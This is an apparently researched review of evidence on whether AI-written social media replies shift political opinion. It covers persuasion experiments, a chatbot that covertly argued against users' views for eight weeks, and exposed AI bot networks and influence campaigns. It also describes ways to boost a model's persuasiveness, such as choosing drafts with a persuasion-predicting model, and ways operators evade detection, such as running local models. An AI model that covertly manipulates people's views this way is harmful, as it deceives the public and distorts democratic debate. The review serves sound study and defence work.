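| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Final average support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.47 |

With open-minded users, a small edit becomes a large shift. With stubborn ones, the network dampens it.

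The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million links between them, using edits estimated from Gemma 3's output. When 60 per cent of users had the model edit every post, the final shift in simulated opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times as large as the shift from a single round of edits, depending on the simulation's settings. The researchers invented the users' opinions, their stubbornness and the share who used the model, so the simulations did not measure changes in real people's views.

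The 60 per cent is also far above the few per cent of Reddit comments that detectors have attributed to models, and in 2026 LinkedIn withdrew its button for improving posts. A platform that edited posts by default might come closer to 60 per cent. The simulation's other main assumption is that readers take each post at face value and move towards it by a fixed proportion, but a partisan may ignore an opponent's post or react against it. On the other hand, the simulated edits influence only readers. If co-writing also changes the writer's mind, as Jakesch and colleagues found, the simulation leaves out one way for a model's lean to spread.

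## Whether results from chatbot conversations carry over to replies

In the largest experiments on machine persuasion, a language model tries to change one person's mind in a private text conversation. These conversations typically move people by about ten points out of 100, compared with two to four points for messages that older models wrote about smoking, guns and taxes. But a reply is usually limited to one turn, and its readers may have come for some other reason.

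### A message or a conversation

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, and Simon puts the number of participants at more than 42,000. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

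Some participants read a single 200-word message instead, which is the closest the study came to testing a reply. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points larger. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points, and the effect of a conversation was 3.6 points larger. A single message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. This suggests that a reply could keep most of a conversation's effect, although these participants had nothing else on the page to read.

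The researchers also tested several ways to make the models more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Sending the best of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
| Sending the best of at least 12 drafts (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
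| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

In the chatbot study, researchers chose among drafts using a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each response would change a participant's mind. Anyone posting replies could do the same, and the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView did something similar with 16 drafts. Persuading with facts is harder in a short reply, which has room for fewer of them. Using personal information made the chatbot's responses only slightly more persuasive. The Reddit experiment also used personal information, but an experiment of its size could hardly have detected such a small gain.

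Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from conversation. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 try to change the views of 3,681 Americans, about half of them on immigration and the rest on whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. Participants outside the control groups got a generic message, a message tailored to them, a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, or a six-turn "motivational interview". The researchers had predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, but all four moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear differences among them.

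This conflicts with the *Science* study less than it seems. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of two points or more. If conversation increases a message's effect by about half, as it did in the *Science* study, it would add only 1.5 points to a three-point effect, a difference their experiments could easily have missed. It is still unclear why GPT-4's effects in their experiments were so much smaller than those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in Britain. The models, issues and instructions all differed.

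In the motivational interview condition, GPT-4 offered no information or arguments of its own. It asked people about their experience and responded to what they said, and their views still changed. This suggests that facts don't account for all of a chatbot's persuasive effect. A reply can't easily use the interview method, since it depends on the other person answering.

### Expert persuaders and a slowed-down AI

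In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

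| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

However, the models had an advantage in speed and length. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about the debaters' length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

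The researchers think the lead came from the number of checkable claims the models could make. The limits cut these from about 37 per conversation to 12, and conditions with more claims were generally more persuasive. But the number of claims can't explain everything, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI while making fewer than half as many. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, so they must have made between four and five.

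*Just the Facts* (2026) gives another reason to think short messages can work. In its experiment, chatbots argued against conspiracy beliefs. Telling the chatbot to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, without detectably weakening its effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or counterarguments greatly weakened the effect. A model can apparently be much briefer if it keeps the facts, but 588 words is still far longer than most replies.

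The slowed AI, whose messages were about as short as a post on X, tied with some of the best debaters in the world after they had practised for hours. It moved people by roughly 9.7 points, about twice as far as random laypeople did. The two figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a model limited to short messages would still persuade people more than ordinary commenters would in a conversation.

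It is less clear whether the slowed AI would persuade more than people with only one message. It had about six turns, or roughly 350 words in total. One 55-word message would contain about two claims.

The limit on speed matters much less in a thread, since most readers arrive after the reply is posted. Reply length depends on the platform. The covert comments on r/ChangeMyView had a median of 226 words, enough for perhaps four to eight claims at the rates in this experiment. But people would also benefit from the slower pace. In the experiment, they couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for their partner, whereas someone writing a comment can spend an hour looking for sources.

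Replies often go to people who disagree, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially disagreed. The lead was 8.7 points among those fairly opposed to the position (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points among those fairly favourable to it (the 75th). The researchers point out that people who already agree have less room to move. Even so, the result makes it less worrying that GPT-3's messages in the earlier policy experiments seemed to work best on people who already leaned towards the messages' position.

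### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

All of these participants talked about politics because a researcher had asked them to. In Kalla's study, some of the 3,160 participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

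Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the standard deviation were 25 points, as in the congestion-charge example, they would be about 0.9 and 9 points on a 100-point scale. The open conversation was therefore about as effective as those in the *Science* study.

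The stealth effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of averages would give it an interval of about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that interval. Even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third of the open conversation's effect, so the difference between the two is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Exposure is probably the main reason for the gap. People mostly use chatbots for other things, and the stealth group's average includes participants who never brought up the policy. The averages don't show how often it came up. If stealthy exchanges about the policy were as persuasive as open conversations, only about one participant in ten can have had a stealthy exchange. If half of the participants had one, it moved them about a fifth as far as an open conversation would have.

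The stealthy exchanges were probably weaker, because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't answer a question about household budgets with 37 claims about economic policy. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey, but fading can't account for most of the gap. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If every stealthy exchange had been as strong as the open conversation and had happened a month before the survey, the remaining effect would be about 0.14, four times what Kalla found.

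Openness about the aim to persuade is unlikely to explain why the open conversation did better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the aim made no detectable difference, and the chatbot still reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 9 points. Kalla's open conversation presumably did better because it guaranteed several minutes of argument about the policy.

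Political replies share features with both of Kalla's conditions. Nobody has to read them, so exposure is as unreliable as it was with the stealth chatbot. But they argue openly about the subject, even if the account posting them is fake, and they appear where people are already discussing it. Kalla changed the exposure and the style of argument together, so the experiment can't show what open arguments would do when exposure is unreliable, as it is with replies.

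### What it costs to get a listener

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. Chen and colleagues addressed this problem in terms of cost, estimating that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. Their comparison depends heavily on one assumption.

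In an initial test with 5,198 participants, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

Meta advertisements inviting people to chat cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. With computing costs included, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting supporter, as the 5-point effect implies, each supporter costs 3.68/0.05, or $74. Recruiting through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, lowered the cost to $48 per supporter.

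For the video, they assumed a cost of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. They also assumed that people who see a video in everyday life respond much less than participants who have to pay attention to it, so they cut its lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. That is one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

That cut leaves only 1 per cent of the effect, the lowest estimate among the 12 academics and campaign specialists Chen and colleagues consulted. They chose it because real-world persuasion often has minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate persuasiveness. The median estimate was 14 per cent, which would lower the cost of ordinary campaigning to about $7 and make it much cheaper than a chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey, though they acknowledge that they may have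 overstated its effect.

Chatbots have improved since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But a chatbot can't persuade people who never start a conversation with it. When the earlier team advertised $1 for a chat, 8,253 people saw the advertisement, and only 73 conversations reached a second statement from the user.

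Chen and colleagues didn't test replies, but they say flooding social media might be more cost-effective. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a reply costs $1, including the accounts needed to post it, and 20 people read it. It would match the cheapest chatbot, at $48 per persuaded voter, if it lastingly persuaded one reader in 960. If each reply had only one reader, about one reader in 48 would have to be persuaded, which is still a lower rate than the one in 20 that Chen and colleagues assumed for a conversation.

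So replies could be much less persuasive than conversations and still be a cheaper way to win supporters, though their reach would limit how many they could win.

### From a private chat to a public thread

One way to guess a reply's effect is to start with the 6.9-point effect of a single GPT-4.5 message and reduce it for each way a thread differs from the experiment.

| Difference | Share of the effect that remains | Where the figure comes from |
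|---|---|---|
| Readers can ignore the message | 14% (range 1% to 60%) | Specialists' guesses about video advertisements |
| A month has passed | About 40% | GPT-4o conversations in the *Science* study |
| The message has 50 words instead of 200 | Unknown | |
| Other people's comments surround it | Unknown | |

Without the unknown steps, this leaves about 0.4 points after a month. The lowest and highest guesses about attention give 0.03 and 1.7 points, a difference of a factor of about 60. Those guesses may not apply to replies, because the specialists were thinking of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, whereas anyone can skip a reply. On the other hand, people who open a thread have chosen to read comments, which isn't true of people who are shown an advertisement.

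The figure for how much the effect fades is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from chatbot conversations. The effect of a message that people read once, without answering it, might fade faster.

Even an effect of 0.4 points could matter, because a reply can have many readers. If 25 people read it and each moves by 0.4 points, the total change is the same as one person moving ten points in a private conversation. A popular thread may have thousands of readers, and a reply costs the same to produce however many people read it. This is the strongest reason to think that replies could matter even though stealth persuasion by a chatbot did so little. With replies, the subject also comes up every time, because the post has already raised it.

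But people who read political threads may be hard to persuade. They probably know more about politics than most participants in these experiments. In the expert study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). The people who know least may never see the thread. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep following relatively little political news, however widely AI spreads.

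In a conversation, a chatbot can also find out what bothers a participant and respond to that, whereas a reply addresses the poster's reasons, which a bystander may not share. If the poster objects to a congestion charge because of the cost and a bystander objects because of the cameras, a good answer about cost won't do much to persuade the bystander. Argyle and colleagues found that generic messages did about as well as tailored ones, which suggests that this mismatch may not matter much. But even their generic messages argued against the reader's own position.

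Other commenters in a thread can point out false claims, which nobody does in a private chatbot conversation. Participants in the expert study were very bad at noticing false claims themselves, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. In the *Science* study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so an operator who used those methods in a thread would give opponents more to correct. Corrections might cancel much of the effect, or they might come too late, or most readers might never scroll down to them. We can't tell which from the conversation experiments, because they had no other commenters.

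The chatbot studies also don't test the warning about swarms. As far as they knew, Kalla's participants spent eight weeks using one ordinary assistant, whereas someone who follows a political forum for that long might see dozens of apparently unconnected people make the same argument.

Repetition may matter a lot, because the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the effect of replies fades at a similar rate, replies posted in January would have little effect by November, and a campaign would do better to post them in the last few weeks before the vote.

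## Evidence from automated influence operations

Covert campaigns have posted LLM-written text on social media since at least 2023, often as replies. University researchers, security companies and OpenAI have exposed some of these campaigns and counted their accounts, posts, views and likes, but none surveyed the people who saw the replies.

### Accounts that only replied

The best-documented reply network operated on X before the 2024 US elections. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) traced at least 686 accounts that posted more than 130,000 times between January and September 2024. Every post was a reply to a real user. The political replies mostly supported Donald Trump and Republican positions or attacked Democrats, though the network also took sides in two Republican primaries. Other replies were about hockey, baseball or football, probably to make the accounts look like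 ordinary fans.

Linvill and Warren at Clemson University could tell that a language model wrote the replies because parts of its instructions leaked into them. One account introduced itself as a model trained by OpenAI. From June 2024, the leaks pointed to Dolphin, a model modified by its developer to refuse fewer requests.

By mid-September the replies had collected 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, or one like for every 42 replies. A typical reply got several dozen views. If the average was 40, the replies had about 5.2 million views and 0.06 likes per 100 views. The hateful Polish replies that Podolak and colleagues left unanswered got more than 3 likes per 100 views. The comparison is rough, because the two studies covered different countries and Podolak and colleagues left out tweets that hardly anyone saw. But a roughly fiftyfold gap suggests that few readers found the network's replies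 appealing.

Likes may not matter much to a campaign like this. Linvill and Warren think it aimed to make support for its candidates look more common than it was, as yard signs do, and people can notice a post without liking it. Even so, Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports Linvill's view that AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year.

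A similar network remained active after the election. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that together posted about 390 replies a day, often within 15 minutes of the post they answered. Alethea, which sells software for detecting such campaigns, found that the varied wording made these accounts harder to connect. The report gives no engagement figures.

The network's messages were inconsistent, which made it poorly suited to faking agreement. Most of its replies praised the Trump administration. But after the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts defended the decision and others attacked Trump and his attorney general. One account praised the broadcaster Rachel Maddow and later condemned her. Alethea suspects that the models' replies reflected the mood online rather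 than a script.

The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* covers a Bot Blocker study of more than 1,360 fake accounts on X, with totals of 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views. The article describes the replies as received by the network, but if the network posted them, each got about 38 views, which matches the Clemson figure. Nearly half of the posts drew likes or comments. In the Clemson network, at most 4 per cent can have drawn a like or a repost, so either the later accounts did much better or other fake accounts supplied some of the reactions.

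The Insider doesn't say whether a language model wrote the posts. It credits Clemson and Alethea with first detecting the network, so the three investigations probably overlap and shouldn't count as evidence of three separate campaigns.

### A botnet that gave itself away

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an earlier network called fox8. ChatGPT often called itself "an AI language model" when it refused a request, and careless operators let their accounts post the refusals. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts. Most seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written, but some looked automated and linked to the same three dubious news sites. The researchers used those links to find 1,140 accounts.

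The accounts in the fox8 botnet mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so they are weak evidence about political persuasion. On average, they had about 150 tweets and 74 followers, and replies made up 36 per cent of their recent activity. They also followed, answered and reposted one another, which raised their engagement without involving real users. Yang and Menczer didn't measure how real users responded.

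Their study is more useful on detection. Botometer, a tool for spotting automated accounts, recognised almost none of the fox8 accounts. A score based on OpenAI's text detector separated fox8 from known human accounts fairly well, but it also flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. The researchers examined the 250 random accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious.

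### Campaigns that OpenAI banned

OpenAI can see what ChatGPT users ask for and then look for the resulting text on public platforms, so it doesn't have to wait for leaked refusals. The table lists comment-posting campaigns from four of its reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI made all the measurements itself, and it seldom gives the number of accounts.

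The last column uses the Brookings Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and rates how far a campaign's content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Campaign and likely origin | What it posted | Engagement | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035, Iran | Tweets on US immigration, Scotland and Ireland | 150 to 350 views each, no likes | 1 |
| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, China | Comments on US electricity prices and tariffs | Little or none | 1 |
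| High Five, Philippines | Thousands of comments praising President Marcos or attacking his vice-president | None above single digits, mostly zero | 2 |
| Uncle Spam, China | Comments on both sides of the US tariff debate | Few or no likes on most posts | 2 |
| Sneer Review, China | Comments under its own videos and tweets | 25,000 likes on two videos, perhaps fake | Low 3, if genuine |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts and Substack replies promoting a supposed think tank | Few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
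| Fish Food, Russia | Batches of comments for X and Telegram | 57 to over 150,000 views within one batch | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone, several countries | Comments defending an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | Usually single digits | Low 4, for articles in news outlets |

An influence operation can fill an empty thread more easily than it can flood a busy one. The High Five operation generated several hundred comments for one Facebook post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, but that post drew about 23,000 comments. The Sneer Review operation generated 220 comments for a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed 199. Most of the comments visible on the video were probably fake, though it is unclear how many real people saw them.

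The Fish Food batch comes closest to a controlled comparison. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most-viewed came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts mattered more than the use of AI. This is probably right, but something else helped too, because the most-viewed tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed, while its account had only about 700 times as many followers.

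Replies depend less on an account's followers for views than original posts do. The Clemson accounts averaged 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, but their replies still got several dozen views each.

OpenAI also obtained an operator's own figures, which are rarer. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit progress reports on covert operations, which used hundreds of staff as well as AI. One report recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) got more than 300 shares or comments. Staff normally have a reason to exaggerate their results, so a figure this low is fairly believable.

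Those operations also had aims other than persuasion. The same user described posting abusive replies to a dissident, Hui Bo, to provoke him into arguing back, then reporting his answers to X as violations. OpenAI couldn't confirm that this happened, but found that X had restricted Hui Bo's account.

OpenAI has an interest in how these cases look, because low engagement suggests that people who misuse its models achieve little, and because two of the campaigns attacked the company or the data centres it depends on. But it published the cases with larger audiences too, and outsiders could check many of the view counts while the posts were still up.

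### Propaganda articles before and after AI

In two experiments, researchers asked people whether they agreed with propaganda after reading it, which the threat reports could not measure. Both experiments tested articles rather than replies, and articles have room for evidence and can look like news.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues used six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with each article's main claim, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three versions of each article. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans each rated the claims on four of the topics without reading anything, then read an article on each of the other two and rated those claims. The propaganda figures that Noels and colleagues cite come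 from this experiment.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Any of GPT-3's 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt edited into fluent English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's best article on each topic, from the edited prompt | 52.7% |

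GPT-3 therefore did nearly as well as the propagandists, and equally well with a little human help. The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have picked the best article on each topic using the same answers they then averaged, so some of the selected articles scored well by chance.

The 19-point rise isn't directly comparable to the two to four points that messages about guns or taxes achieved, because it is a rise in the share of people who agreed, whereas the policy studies measured average ratings. The claims were also unfamiliar, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, and people with no opinion on a claim can easily accept what an article has just told them. The original articles were also an undemanding human baseline, since only about half of readers thought them well written.

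In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian influence operation before and after it adopted AI. Its site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied stories from partisan sites almost word for word. From 20 September, it used GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, with a slant against Ukraine and the Democrats.

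Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues compared it with the site's busier months and left out a lull just before the switch. Including the lull would have made the rise look larger. They can't rule out that the operators made another change at the same time, such as hiring more staff.

It is less clear that the site covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is zero when an article is entirely about one topic and rises as it mixes in others. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it measures how mixed each article was, so a site that published 28 single-topic articles on 28 different subjects would score zero. The site's sources are better evidence, since it could now take stories from mainstream outlets and have GPT-3 add the slant.

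The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten published before the site switched to GPT-3 and ten published after. Both kinds raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. The reported *p* value of 0.513 implies a confidence interval from roughly −2 to 5, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely. The older articles were other outlets' journalism, so the study compared GPT-3's text with professional writing rather than with the operators' own prose.

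DC Weekly reached a large audience mainly by helping to spread more than a dozen carefully invented stories, rather than through these articles. One story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users and members of Congress repeated it. Wack and colleagues think the ordinary articles served mostly to make the site look genuine. Replies could also make a fake account look genuine, as the Clemson network's comments about hockey probably did.

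### Whether a fake crowd persuades

A swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues warn about works only if a reader notices several accounts agreeing, takes them for separate people, treats their agreement as evidence and then revises their own view. The exposed campaigns mostly failed at the first step because too few people saw them.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested the later steps on a small scale. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss two questions in a group chat with three agents, all run by GPT-4o. One question was about facts and the other about values, such as a policy preference. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and again during each of its four rounds. Lee and Lee randomly assigned them to one of three arrangements:

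- All three agents disagreed with the participant throughout.
- One agent disagreed and two agreed throughout.
- One agent disagreed at first, and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds.

On the factual question, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed. Depending on the round, they moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations further than when the agents switched sides gradually. A lone dissenter moved people least. On the question about values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

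These figures count movement in either direction, so a shift away from the agents' position adds as much as a shift toward it. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. In the analysis that took direction into account, unanimous opposition and the gradual switch differed by about four points, which just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

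Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among the agents affects people independently of what the agents argue, but their design doesn't quite show this. Three opposing agents can supply three times as many opposing arguments as one, and chatbots that make more factual claims tend to persuade people more. A better test would show everyone the same arguments and vary only how many accounts posted them.

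The group chat also differs from a thread of fake accounts because participants knew the agents were AI. They had little reason to treat three agents as independent sources, yet many of their opinions shifted. Readers who believed the accounts belonged to unconnected strangers might shift further.

Other differences suggest that a real swarm would have less influence than the agents in the experiment. The agents spoke directly to each participant for four rounds about a view the participant had just stated, and nobody else was there to object, as someone could in a thread. The Clemson accounts never answered people who replied to them, and that sort of unresponsiveness made Lee and Lee's participants suspicious. The agents also had less influence on questions of values, which are central to many political disputes. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that apparent agreement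 matters, but it is a poor guide to how persuasive a swarm would be.

### Failed campaigns, or careless ones

Most of the exposed campaigns got little response from real users. Perhaps LLM replies rarely work, or perhaps the campaigns that work have not been exposed.

The way investigators find campaigns gives some reason to suspect the second. Leaked text exposed both fox8 and the Clemson network, and an operator who doesn't filter out refusals probably isn't testing which messages persuade people either. Menczer, in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, calls the coders behind fox8 "a bit sloppy". The broadcaster DW describes a supposed Democratic voter whose account wrote a poem when another user told it to. A careful operator can avoid such mistakes. Olejnik points out in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) that operators can also run a small model on an ordinary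 computer, where no AI company can see the requests.

Exposed campaigns could give a misleading picture of how often campaigns work. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, 90 are careless and achieve nothing, and investigators catch 40 per cent of them. The other ten are careful and effective, and investigators catch 10 per cent of those. The public would learn of 36 failures and one success, and might conclude that about 3 per cent of campaigns work, when the true share is 10 per cent.

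However, people are more likely to notice a campaign that reaches millions. DC Weekly's best-known story, for example, spread widely enough to become news. The Chinese operator's tally should also include posts that no investigator ever found, and almost all of those did poorly too. It is therefore unlikely that many campaigns are getting huge public responses without anyone noticing.

Small effects on silent readers are much harder to rule out, even for campaigns that investigators have exposed. The Clemson network's 5.2 million views allow a rough estimate of their total size. If each view came from a different person and moved that person by 0.4 points (the rough estimate for a single message after a month), the total would equal about 21,000 people going from complete opposition to complete support. Averaged over the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024, that is 0.013 points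 per voter. These assumptions mostly overstate the effect, since many views were repeats and many replies were about sport, but they leave out any extra effect of many accounts appearing to agree.

Platforms could find out whether undetected campaigns do better than exposed ones by taking a random sample of political replies and checking the accounts behind them. Login locations, devices and payment records can reveal covert accounts however well their replies are written. If the covert accounts in the sample drew much more engagement than the ones investigators usually catch, the exposed campaigns would be a misleading guide to the rest. X made some data of this kind public when it began to display where accounts were registered. The Insider describes seven accounts that posed as French men living in the United States but were all registered in Thailand.

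A platform that discovers a network could measure silent effects by immediately hiding the network's replies from a random half of users while it investigates, then surveying both halves. If survey answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 0.4-point shift would take about 61,000 people in each half, or about 12,000 if the platform knew their earlier views. Few outside researchers could afford a survey of that size, but a large platform could run one on its own users.
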